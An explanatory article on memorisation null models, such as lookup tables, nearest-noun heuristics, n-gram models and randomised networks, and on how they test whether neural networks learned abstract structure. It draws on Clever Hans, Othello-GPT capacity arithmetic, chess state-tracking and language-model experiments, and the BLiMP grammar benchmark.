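# Null models for memorisation: ruling out shallow explanations before claiming that a neural network learned abstract structure

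## What is a memorisation null model?

A memorisation null model is a deliberately shallow system that researchers run on the same test as a neural network to find out how high a score is possible without the ability being tested. Some store answers and others apply crude rules, but their builders know that all of them lack the abstract structure the test is meant to detect. If such a system scores nearly as well as the network, the network's score is poor evidence that it has learned anything deeper. The word "null" comes from statistics, where the null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a researcher has to rule out before claiming a more interesting one.

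A memorisation null model is needed because a neural network can succeed in more than one way. A network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. Training data are the examples used to adjust the parameters, and test data are examples not used in training. Memorisation is success that depends on having stored particular training examples, and generalisation is success on examples outside the training data.

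A perfect score on the training data does not show whether a network memorised the data or learned abstract structure. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points out that modern networks can fit arbitrary labels, even ones with no meaningful relation to the inputs. Freeborn adds that the same kind of network generalises well when the labels are real, so the capacity to memorise does not show that a given network did memorise.

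Good results on test data rule out memorisation only if the data are really new, and often they are not. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. The entry on AI model evaluation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) warns that outsiders often cannot check for it, because the training data are vast or secret. A model that has never seen the exact question may also piece an answer together from similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. Even when a question is entirely new, a model may be able to answer it by relying on a crude cue.

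Most claims about networks concern abstract structure, meaning a rule, category or state description that applies to cases never seen in training. Jean Berko gave the classic demonstration with children in 1958. When she told them about a creature called a "wug", they formed the plural "wugs", which they could not have stored because they had never heard it. Such evidence still needs careful interpretation, because Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, built models that only memorise and still reproduced a learning pattern others had taken as a sign of abstraction.

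Much of the research concerns language models, networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. Nobody teaches such a network what a subject or a plural is, so it learned any grammar it has because grammar helps with prediction. Researchers therefore examine its internal activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes an input, as well as its answers. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from those activations.

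A world model is a network's internal representation of the situation that produced its data, such as the state of a game board. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images. The network contains a world model if some simple function can turn its activations into the robot's position on a floor plan. Perfect behaviour is not enough for them, because a lookup table, meaning a list of stored inputs and answers, could give the next board for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, and it would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the same state directly from the input. This condition is a comparison with a null model, since a probe on the raw input has no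 access to anything the network has computed.

### Clever Hans

A stallion called Hans is the standard example of reaching a right answer by a shallow route. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums, read numbers from cards and named the day of the week for a given date. A commission of thirteen people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

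In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's correct answers. The main test used questions whose answers nobody present knew. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when the questioner could not. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures.

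Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not. The questioners unknowingly leaned forward a little when the tapping began and jerked their heads up slightly when the count was right. Hans stopped tapping when he saw the jerk.

An earlier test with smaller blinders shows how easily a control can fail. In 39 of the 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the blinders, and he answered 72% of these correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans couldn't see anyone. By that count, Hans was right a little over half the time without seeing anyone, which would have seemed to refute the correct explanation that he relied on visual cues.

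Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote. She concludes that researchers should design control experiments for every other strategy that could produce the behaviour, a principle "largely ignored in AI evaluation". *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives a similar example from image recognition. Networks that classify photographs as accurately as people do can fail badly after changes to the pictures that no human viewer would notice, which suggests that the networks had been relying on texture and other superficial features.

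### The logic of the comparison

Pfungst removed the cue, and the score collapsed. A null model test does the reverse, keeping only the cue and measuring the score it can produce. Both procedures rest on the principle that a score is evidence of structure only to the extent that a system without that structure could not reach it. If a system known to lack the rule would score 90%, then a network is about as likely to score 90% without the rule as with it, so that score is little evidence that the network learned the rule.

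Chance is a weak comparison because it is the score of a system that guesses, and a trained network hardly ever guesses, even if it hasn't learned the rule. It will have learned something from its data, perhaps that certain words go together or that one answer is more common than the other. Beating chance therefore rules out only guessing, an explanation that few people believed. Hans scored far above chance, so if the investigators had tested only for that, they would have concluded that he could do arithmetic.

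*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about studies of internal activations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that appeared to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper demonstrates a similar problem in BERT, a language model, by replacing its trained parameters with random ones and feeding it 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on the activations can still predict, to some extent, whether a review is favourable. The randomised network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the input words. Ordinary statistical corrections remove some artefacts of this kind. According to the paper, the harder cases are effects that look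 large compared with chance but disappear when compared with a randomised network.

If a null model matches the network, the network may still have learned the abstract structure, but the test doesn't show whether it has. A network that outperforms the null model could still be relying on a different shallow strategy, because the comparison rules out only the one that the null model implements.

Mitchell's essay has a good example of the second limit from psychology. A 2007 study found that infants who watched a puppet struggle up a hill preferred the character who helped it to the one who pushed it down. The experimenters had run sound controls for other explanations, including a preference for upward motion, but nobody had considered that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. Another group noticed this five years later. When they varied the bouncing, the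 infants preferred whichever character appeared in the scene with the bounce, and when the climber bounced in both scenes, the preference disappeared. The first study's lead author disputed that reading, but a replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper.

The choice of null model and its strength both matter. A null model that is too weak is little better than a chance baseline, while one that is too strong may contain the abstract structure it is supposed to lack.

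### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A test of 1,000 items checks whether a language model makes English verbs agree with their subjects. Each item gives the start of a sentence and two forms of the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are/is", and the model's answer is the form to which it assigns the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

One null model for this task is the rule "agree with the nearest noun", which doesn't identify the subject. For "The key to the cabinet", the rule correctly gives "is" because both nouns are singular. For "The keys to the cabinet", it also gives "is", but the correct verb is "are". If 800 of the 1,000 items are like the first example and 200 are like the second, the null model scores 80%.

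A network scores 92%, which is 42 points above chance, but its margin, the network's score minus the score of the strongest relevant null model, is only 12 points. The network answers 796 of the 800 items that the rule of thumb gets right, but only 124 of the 200 that the rule gets wrong, a score of 62%.

A system that always followed the nearest noun would get none of the 200 right. One that tossed a coin on them would get about 100, give or take 7, and the network's 124 is more than three times that spread above 100. A system that followed the true subject 62% of the time and the nearest noun otherwise would get all of the 800 and about 124 of the 200, or 924 in total, which is very close to the network's 920. The network has some sensitivity to the subject and a strong pull towards the nearest noun, though you can't see that pull from the 92% figure alone.

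The headline figure also depends on the make-up of the test. Keep the network exactly as it is, with 99.5% on the easy items and 62% on the hard ones, and change only the proportions:

| Share of items where the rule of thumb fails | Chance | Nearest noun | Network | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 95% | 97.6% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 92.0% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80.8% | 30.8 |

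The network scores highest on the test that gives the least evidence about what it learned. Comparing its scores with chance would not reveal this, because chance is 50% on every test. The extreme case is a diagnostic set, which contains only items where the heuristic and the true rule disagree. On this set, the network scores 62% and the null model scores zero.

It is harder to tell whether 62% means that the network lacks the rule, because the network could have a rule that it applies unreliably or a patchwork of narrower rules. People also make agreement attraction errors, which *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) describes as systematic errors in which the verb agrees with an intervening noun instead of the head of the subject, but we don't conclude from them that English speakers have no rule of agreement. All the language models in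 *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) favoured the grammatical verb overall, but after a singular subject, an intervening plural noun made a wrong plural verb more probable. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) takes the drop in accuracy on such sentences as a possible sign of surface heuristics, though according to the OECS entry, a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.

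A better test can narrow the possible explanations. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses 2,800 pairs of sentences in four equal groups, with zero, one, two or three nouns of the opposite grammatical number between subject and verb. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would be right only in the group with no intervening noun, so it would score 25%, well below chance. The experimenters then replace the subject with "wug" or "wugs", so a model can't rely on familiar noun-verb pairings.

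### Families of null model

The nearest-noun rule is one null model among many, and the simplest way to sort them is by what they lack.

- The rule: a lookup table has only stored answers, while a surface heuristic, a rule of thumb like the one above, often gives the right answer without using the structure.
- Long context: an n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last n−1 words, so it cannot connect a verb with a subject further back.
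- Part of the question: a partial-input baseline is a classifier that never sees some part of the question without which the task should be impossible.
- Correct labels: a network or probe that learns from shuffled answers shows what the fitting procedure can achieve when there is nothing real to learn.
- Training: a network with random parameters has the same architecture and receives the same inputs, but has learned nothing from data.

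Different null models test different explanations, so a single study may need more than one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes a standard of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, tests whether pushing a network's activations in a certain direction changes its output. One of its null models shuffles the labels and repeats the whole estimation, to check whether the fitting procedure alone would produce a direction with the same effect. The other pushes the activations in a random direction with the statistical spread of real activations, to check whether any typical push would have the same effect. A direction that has a larger effect than the random push may still be a product of the fitting procedure, and only the shuffled labels can reveal this.

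## Could the network have stored the answers?

The simplest way to do well on a test without learning a rule is to store the answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation using only stored answers. He meant it as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle write down and store all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the judge's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

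The programmers did all the thinking in advance, and Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its replies would still be as sensible as a person's, even to questions that no judge asks, because the list covers those too. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't reveal how a system produces its answers. Block went further and defended what he called psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it.

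McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, traces the idea to a 1956 remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy and disputes the verdict that such a machine is no more intelligent than a toaster. If someone had written an intelligent program, automatic rules could turn it into a table by working out all its replies beforehand, and McDermott sees no reason to deny the table any mental states we would grant the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply in a philosophy journal, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing.

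Block's argument needs a fixed time limit, and McDermott adds that the judges must not compare notes, since the same table governs every conversation. Neither restriction applies to researchers testing a neural network. Block also put no limit on the size of his machine, whereas a real network has a fixed size, so researchers can count its parameters and ask whether the table would fit. If each message may have up to 500 characters, as McDermott assumes, and the keyboard offers 95 different characters, the judge has about 10^989 possible opening messages. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

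### Three grades of table

An exact-match table is a lookup table that holds the whole training set. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. Leaving aside lucky guesses, this null model's score is the share of test items that occur in the training data with the right answer, so researchers can calculate it without building the table.

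A nearest-neighbour table returns the answer of the most similar stored case, so it gives an answer even for inputs it has not stored. A function K(x, x′) measures similarity and is larger the more alike two inputs are. Yetman gives the example of a table that translates English into French and compares words by the pairs of adjacent letters they contain. It stores "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The new word "kitty" shares three pairs (ki, it, tt) with "kitten" and none with "cat", so the table returns *chaton*, a reasonable translation. A right answer to a new question therefore rules out an exact-match table but not a nearest-neighbour table. The method fails on 13 × 12, where the nearest stored case is 12 × 12 and the table returns 144 instead of 156.

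The third grade is a similarity-weighted vote, in which every stored case counts towards its own answer in proportion to its similarity to the new input:

support for answer a = (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over stored cases whose answer is a) ÷ (sum of K(x, xᵢ) over all stored cases)

The system returns the answer with the most support. If the closest case has similarity 3 and answer A, while two others have similarity 2 and answer B, the nearest-neighbour table returns A and the vote returns B, by 4 to 3. The faster similarity decreases with distance, the more the vote behaves like a nearest-neighbour table. If similarity hardly decreases, the vote always returns the most common answer in the training data.

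In a more powerful version, a fitting procedure decides how much each stored case counts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this version under its usual name, kernel regression:

f(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + w₂K(x, x₂) + … + wₙK(x, xₙ)

The weights w can be negative, and for a yes-or-no question the sign of f gives the answer.

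A table that answers new cases by their similarity to stored ones can stop being a null model when its weights are fitted. In the 12 × 12 multiplication table, a plain weighted average of the products can never exceed 144, the largest of them. Now let the similarity between the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) be (ac + bd)², and fit the weights to all the stored products. The similarity expands to a²c² + 2abcd + b²d², so any weighted sum of similarities to the stored pairs is a combination of a², ab and b². The only combination that matches all the stored products is ab itself, so the system answers 156 for 13 × 12 and is right for every other pair of numbers too. It still consists of stored cases and a similarity measure, but the measure has multiplication built into it. Anyone who uses a similarity-based null model has to state the measure and check that it doesn't contain the structure being tested.

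Yetman similarly argues that "approximate retrieval" in language models is one way for representations to work, rather than an alternative to them. A system that sorts new inputs by their letter pairs, for example, is already using a representation of letter pairs. Whether a null model is shallow therefore depends on which features it compares. Comparing letter pairs is a shallow way to judge grammar, but comparing syntactic patterns would not be.

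A network that has stored some answers may also have learned a rule. Farné and colleagues analyse training sets in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random. With enough capacity, a single learner can recover the rule and also memorise the random labels, much as an English speaker forms "jumped" by rule and remembers "went".

### Would the table fit?

To judge whether a network could have stored its training data, we need to know how much a parameter can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style models on random strings of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads). Each token was drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carries 11 bits of information and each string carries 704. The strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than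 chance only by storing them. The amount a model has stored is the number of bits saved by using its predictions to encode the strings.

As the training set grew, the stored total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) had earlier estimated 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the current range.

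The capacity argument works well for Othello-GPT, a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to continue transcripts of the board game Othello with legal moves. Its training set had 20 million games. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives an average length of 60 moves for such games.

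1. The network has 8 layers of width 512. A standard layer of this type has about 12 × 512² parameters, which makes about 25 million in all.
2. At 3.6 bits each, 25 million parameters can store about 90 million bits.
3. Divided among 20 million games, that is 4.5 bits per game.
4. A random choice among four equally likely moves carries 2 bits. If every move were such a choice, a game of 60 moves would carry 120 bits, and for most of a game the players have more than four legal moves.

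The network is therefore too small by a factor of at least 27 to store all the games. It could store about 750,000 of them, under 4%, and would need some 670 million parameters to store the full set. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure for capacity. Even if all 32 bits of every parameter were used to store games, the network would have only 40 bits per game. A table would need about 97, even after saving about 23 bits per game by not recording the order of the games.

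This excludes verbatim storage of the training set, but not compressed patterns. To pass the test, the network has to produce a legal move, which takes far less information than reproducing a game. It might store which squares tend to follow which, or a rule for legality that usually works. Either would take little space and be useful in millions of games. Common openings would also take little space, since Othello has only four possible first moves and each begins millions of the training games.

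For language models the average is even smaller. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which at 3.6 bits per parameter comes to about 0.002 bits per token. Yet language models do reproduce passages word for word, and Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that they do so more often when the model is larger, the passage occurs more often in the training data, and the prompt is longer. A network that cannot store everything may still have stored the items on a particular test, especially if they are famous.

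A word-for-word match doesn't prove storage either. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text, then compared how often a model correctly completed passages from it with how often it correctly completed unseen passages, which served as the null model for recall. With enough training text, the two rates were almost the same, so the model was predicting the training passages rather than recalling them.

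In the same experiments, performance on unseen text began to improve only once the training data exceeded the model's capacity. One theory that Morris and colleagues mention is that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them. That information need not be a rule, though, since the frequency of each word is also information that many examples share.

### How much of the test was in the training data?

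A capacity calculation covers the whole training set, so a claim about a particular test needs a count of its overlap with the training data. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) provides one. Its networks read the moves of a chess game and, after each move, give the complete state of play: the contents of all 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. An answer is correct only if all 75 parts are right. The networks trained on about 10 million human games from the website Lichess and received the correct state at every step. The benchmark therefore measures how well a network tracks the board when trained on the correct states, not whether it would learn to do so from the moves alone.

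Only 5 of the 10,000 human test games duplicate training games, but many begin with the same openings. Walker and Lyons counted prefixes, the sequences of moves from the start of a game up to some point, and found that 17.24% of those in the test games also occur in training. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so the overlap in states is higher, at 22.52% ignoring the move counters. For games of random legal moves, the two figures are 1.22% and 2.33%.

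A prefix determines the state completely, so the prefix figures are also the scores of an exact-match table. In each human game, the table would get about 12 items right: the starting position and the first 11 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). In a random game, it would be right for about three half-moves.

Random games average about 328 half-moves, compared with 69 for human games, so Walker and Lyons also tested random games cut to human lengths. The next table gives the range of scores across their four architectures.

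| Parameters | Human games | Human games, unseen prefixes | Random games, human length | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match table | 17.2% | 0% | about 5.7% | 1.2% |
| About 3 million | 26.7–52.0% | at least 11–42% | 12.4–26.5% | 2.6–5.7% |
| About 8 million | 74.4–99.1% | at least 69–99% | 39.1–88.4% | 8.6–36.2% |
| 17–21 million | 99.85–99.94% | at least 99.8% | 92.5–98.1% | 56.9–70.9% |
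| 35–43 million | 99.95–99.99% | 99.93–99.98% | 96.6–99.0% | 61.2–81.1% |

Walker and Lyons report accuracy on unseen prefixes only for the largest models. The other values in that column are lower limits, calculated by assuming that a network got every seen prefix right. The 5.7% is also calculated, by spreading the same few opening moves over the shorter games.

Exact storage cannot explain the larger models' results, because they are almost perfect on prefixes that never occurred in training. It is a more plausible explanation for the smallest Transformer, whose score of 26.7% is only about 9 points above the exact-match table's. Comparing the model only with chance would make its score look more impressive, since chance is practically zero when 75 parts must all be right.

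Unseen positions from human games still resemble other positions from human games, and random play removes much of that resemblance. Every move in the random games occurs in training, so unfamiliar moves cannot explain a drop in score. The 8-million-parameter Transformer scored 74.4% on human games but 39.1% on random games of the same length, which suggests that it relied heavily on the habits of human players. The largest models' scores fell by between 1 and 3.4 points.

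The much lower scores on full-length random games are weaker evidence that the networks relied on stored patterns, because these games also require accuracy over far more moves. The largest Gated DeltaNet, one of three recurrent architectures in the comparison, scored 98.7% on the shortened games and 61.2% on the full ones. On the full games, it got the whole board right 87.4% of the time but the move counters only 65.9% of the time, so many of its errors were in counting.

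Walker and Lyons compare the networks with one another, not with a nearest-neighbour table. Such a table would probably do badly, since one misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong, but its score would show how much of the networks' success on unseen prefixes could be explained by resemblance to training prefixes.

### When the training data are secret

Nobody outside the companies that build the leading language models can count overlap in this way. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated it instead, by sorting chess positions according to how close they probably are to anything in the training data. They made three sets of 500:

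- Familiar positions had each occurred in at least 1,000 games in a database of master-level play.
- Intermediate positions came from ten random legal moves by each side and did not occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions had the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

They gave each position to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 and asked for the best move. They ran GPT-5 at two settings, minimal and moderate reasoning. They collected the GPT answers in autumn 2025 and the others in March 2026, so none of these models is the newest of its line. The table shows how often each model proposed an illegal move.

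| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures come from moves written as a pair of squares, and those for the other two families from moves in standard chess notation, so small differences between families mean little. Claude's last figure includes 200 answers that hit a length limit, and without them it is 54.3%.

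Move quality followed the same gradient. Pleiss and colleagues measured it against a chess engine and used a player that picks random legal moves as a null model. Leaving illegal moves aside, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning beat the random player by a factor of about four on familiar positions. None of the GPT models beat it on unfamiliar positions without extended reasoning.

A system that relied on stored positions would show this gradient, but so would a competent player if the unfamiliar positions were harder. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this confound. Their sets also differ in material, pawn structure and number of legal moves, and they had no human players for comparison. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its average loss per move ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 hundredths of a pawn across the three sets. Memorised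 human openings cannot explain that spread, although random placements are probably unlike the engine's own training games too.

Pleiss and colleagues give more weight to the illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position and testing a move against them is a bounded task. Their own breakdown weakens this argument, because the player to move was in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check may only make moves that end the check. Positions with check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves in the unfamiliar set, depending on the model. Among positions without check, every model's illegal-move rate still rose from the intermediate to the unfamiliar set, with GPT-4o's rising from 32.7% to 51.7%.

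For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, the rise was from zero to only 0.9%, compared with 21.9% when the player was in check. Almost all of its trouble with unfamiliar positions occurred in check. A test could separate the effect of check from that of unfamiliarity by including the same number of checks in every set. To control for other differences, Pleiss and colleagues similarly propose using rare positions that can arise in real play, matched for material and number of legal moves.

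## Could statistics of short word sequences produce the result?

A lookup table fails on nearly every new sentence, because sentences longer than a few words rarely recur. Short sequences of words recur often, and an n-gram model uses only those. It records how often each word followed each short sequence, and does not represent subjects, verbs or clauses.

### Scoring a sentence with counts

An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from counts in its training text:

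P(word | previous n−1 words) = (times the word followed those n−1 words) ÷ (times those n−1 words occurred)

A bigram model (n = 2) predicts each word from the one before it, a trigram model from the previous two and a 5-gram model from the previous four. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so one word combination that never occurred in training makes the product zero. If that happens to both sentences in a pair, the model can't rank them.

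Add-k smoothing avoids the zeros by adding a small constant k to every count. With a vocabulary of V words, the formula becomes:

P(word | context) = (count of the context followed by the word + k) ÷ (count of the context + k × V)

Suppose "the keys" occurs 50 times, followed 20 times by "are" and never by "were", and the vocabulary has 10,000 words. Without smoothing, the probability of "are" is 40% and that of "were" is 0. Adding k = 0.01 to the count of every possible next word changes these to 13.3% and 0.007%. With k = 1, the probability of "are" drops to 0.2%, so a badly chosen k can make the null model's predictions much worse.

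Backing off is another remedy. When the full context gives a count of zero, the model drops the earliest word of the context and uses the count for the shorter one. For "The keys to the cabinet are/is", a 5-gram model's context includes "keys". But if its training text never contained "keys to the cabinet are" or "keys to the cabinet is", it backs off to shorter contexts, and once only "the cabinet" is left, it will probably predict "is". Interpolation, a third method, averages the estimates from longer and shorter contexts.

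Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, used interpolation to score pairs of questions. Their training text was 9,643 utterances that adults had addressed to one-year-olds. They gave equal weight to the word pair and to the second word alone:

P(b | a) = ½ × count(a b) ÷ count(a) + ½ × count(b) ÷ (number of words in the text)

One of their sentence pairs was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Both sentences contain "is the", "the little", "little boy" and "boy who", so they differ in only three word pairs each. The table gives the smoothed probabilities of those word pairs in a common unit, which doesn't affect the comparison.

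| Question | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 | 0.162 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 | 0.0086 |

The model scores the grammatical question about 19 times higher. Of the six word pairs, only "who is" occurred in the training text. The values for the other five reflect only how common the second word is, and most of them cancel out. This leaves "who is" at 134.84 against "crying is" at 7.18.

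### The auxiliary-fronting dispute

These questions come from a long argument about how children learn language. To turn "The boy who is crying is hurt" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simple questions could equally conclude that the first "is" moves. Noam Chomsky argued that children get such questions right before they have heard relevant examples, so they must have some innate knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this argument the poverty of the stimulus.

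In 2005, Reali and Christiansen argued in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* that the speech children hear contains enough indirect evidence for them to learn to form questions like "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" They trained a bigram model on 10,705 utterances spoken to children aged 13 to 21 months, none of which was a question of this type. The model chose the grammatical question in 96 of 100 test pairs.

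They treated the bigram model as a simple learner whose success showed what a child could pick up from statistics. But a bigram model cannot represent a main clause, so a neural network that gets 96% on these pairs may not represent one either.

Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own sentences and got 87% correct. They traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to the word pairs "who is" and "that is". The template for the test sentences put one of these pairs in every grammatical question and split it up in the ungrammatical version.

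The training text did not even contain these pairs in relative clauses. All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from sentences such as "That is a rose". The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words for two purposes. When Kam and colleagues relabelled the relative pronouns as "who-rel" and "that-rel", as if English had separate words for them, the score fell to 18%. They then tried related constructions:

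| Test | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Right if ties count half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original construction | 87% | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| Separate relative pronouns | 18% | 36% | 46% | 41% |
| "The" as the relative pronoun | 18% | 37% | 45% | 40.5% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| Dutch questions that move the main verb | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% | 38.8% |

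The last column, which isn't in the original paper, makes the scores comparable with a chance level of 50%. By that measure, the model did slightly better than chance on the wagon questions, getting 35 of the 50 pairs it decided right. It was at or below chance on all the other questions outside the original construction.

The small training text partly explains the poor results, since only 32% of the word pairs in the test sentences occurred in it. But in a 2007 study, Kam had found only modest improvements on the wagon and cookie questions with larger samples and speech to older children. Kam and colleagues also left open whether more powerful statistical learners would succeed. Reali and Christiansen had also tested a trigram model and a small neural network, but only on the original construction.

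The template itself supplied the cue, which matters for test design. According to Kam and colleagues, a bigram model is likely to succeed whenever a common word pair appears regularly in the grammatical sentences but not in the ungrammatical ones. A test designer can look for such pairs before running any network by listing the word pairs that differ between the two versions and counting them in a large text. Testing the same rule in several constructions, including some where the common pair is in the ungrammatical sentence, also helps, because a learner that has the rule should do well on all of them.

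### Grammar benchmarks

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a widely used test of English grammar, applies the same method on a larger scale. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, generated from templates written by linguists. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The results include a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion tokens of news text, so they show the margin between the neural networks and the 5-gram model for each type of grammar. The network in the table is GPT-2, which was the best of the three tested but is now a historical system.

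| Type and example | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Margin (points) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives: "Many girls insulted themselves/herself" | 47.9% | 99.6% | 51.7 | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement: "These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla" | 60.3% | 89.0% | 28.7 | 90.9% |
| Verbs and their objects: "Rose wasn't disturbing/boasting Mark" | 71.9% | 78.3% | 6.4 | 90.0% |
| Irregular forms: "Aaron broke/broken the unicycle" | 79.5% | 84.1% | 4.6 | 97.0% |
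| All twelve types | 61.2% | 81.5% | 20.3 | 88.6% |

GPT-2 scored 84.1% on irregular forms, 4.6 points above the short-sequence baseline, and 89.0% on agreement, 28.7 points above it. The agreement result is therefore much better evidence that GPT-2 learned something beyond short sequences. Both margins also partly reflect the amount of training data, since GPT-2 trained on roughly 8 billion tokens.

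As expected, the 5-gram model's accuracy on pairs like "Ron saw that man/men" fell by an average of 35 points when an adjective came between "that" and the noun, as in "that nice man/men". The networks lost only 3 to 5 points. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that local word statistics alone probably couldn't solve BLiMP.

That is true of the average, but many of the 67 sets are much easier. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, point out that in four of the six sets on subject–verb agreement, the verb comes straight after its subject. The 5-gram model does almost as well as the networks on these four. In the other two sets, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, and the 5-gram model falls far below chance. But the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a network could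 get every pair right with the rule "agree with the first noun". Vázquez Martínez and colleagues judge about half of BLiMP's sets to be uninformative in the same way as the four easy ones.

They also compared n-gram models with BabyBERTa, a small network trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. One 5-gram model used the words of the same text, and the other used only their parts of speech. The second model is given grammatical categories, so it can serve as a null model only for structure beyond them. On Zorro, a benchmark like BLiMP but with a child's vocabulary, BabyBERTa averaged 78.9%, the word model 63.4% and the part-of-speech model 57.6%. Yet at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets and on about a third of BLiMP's.

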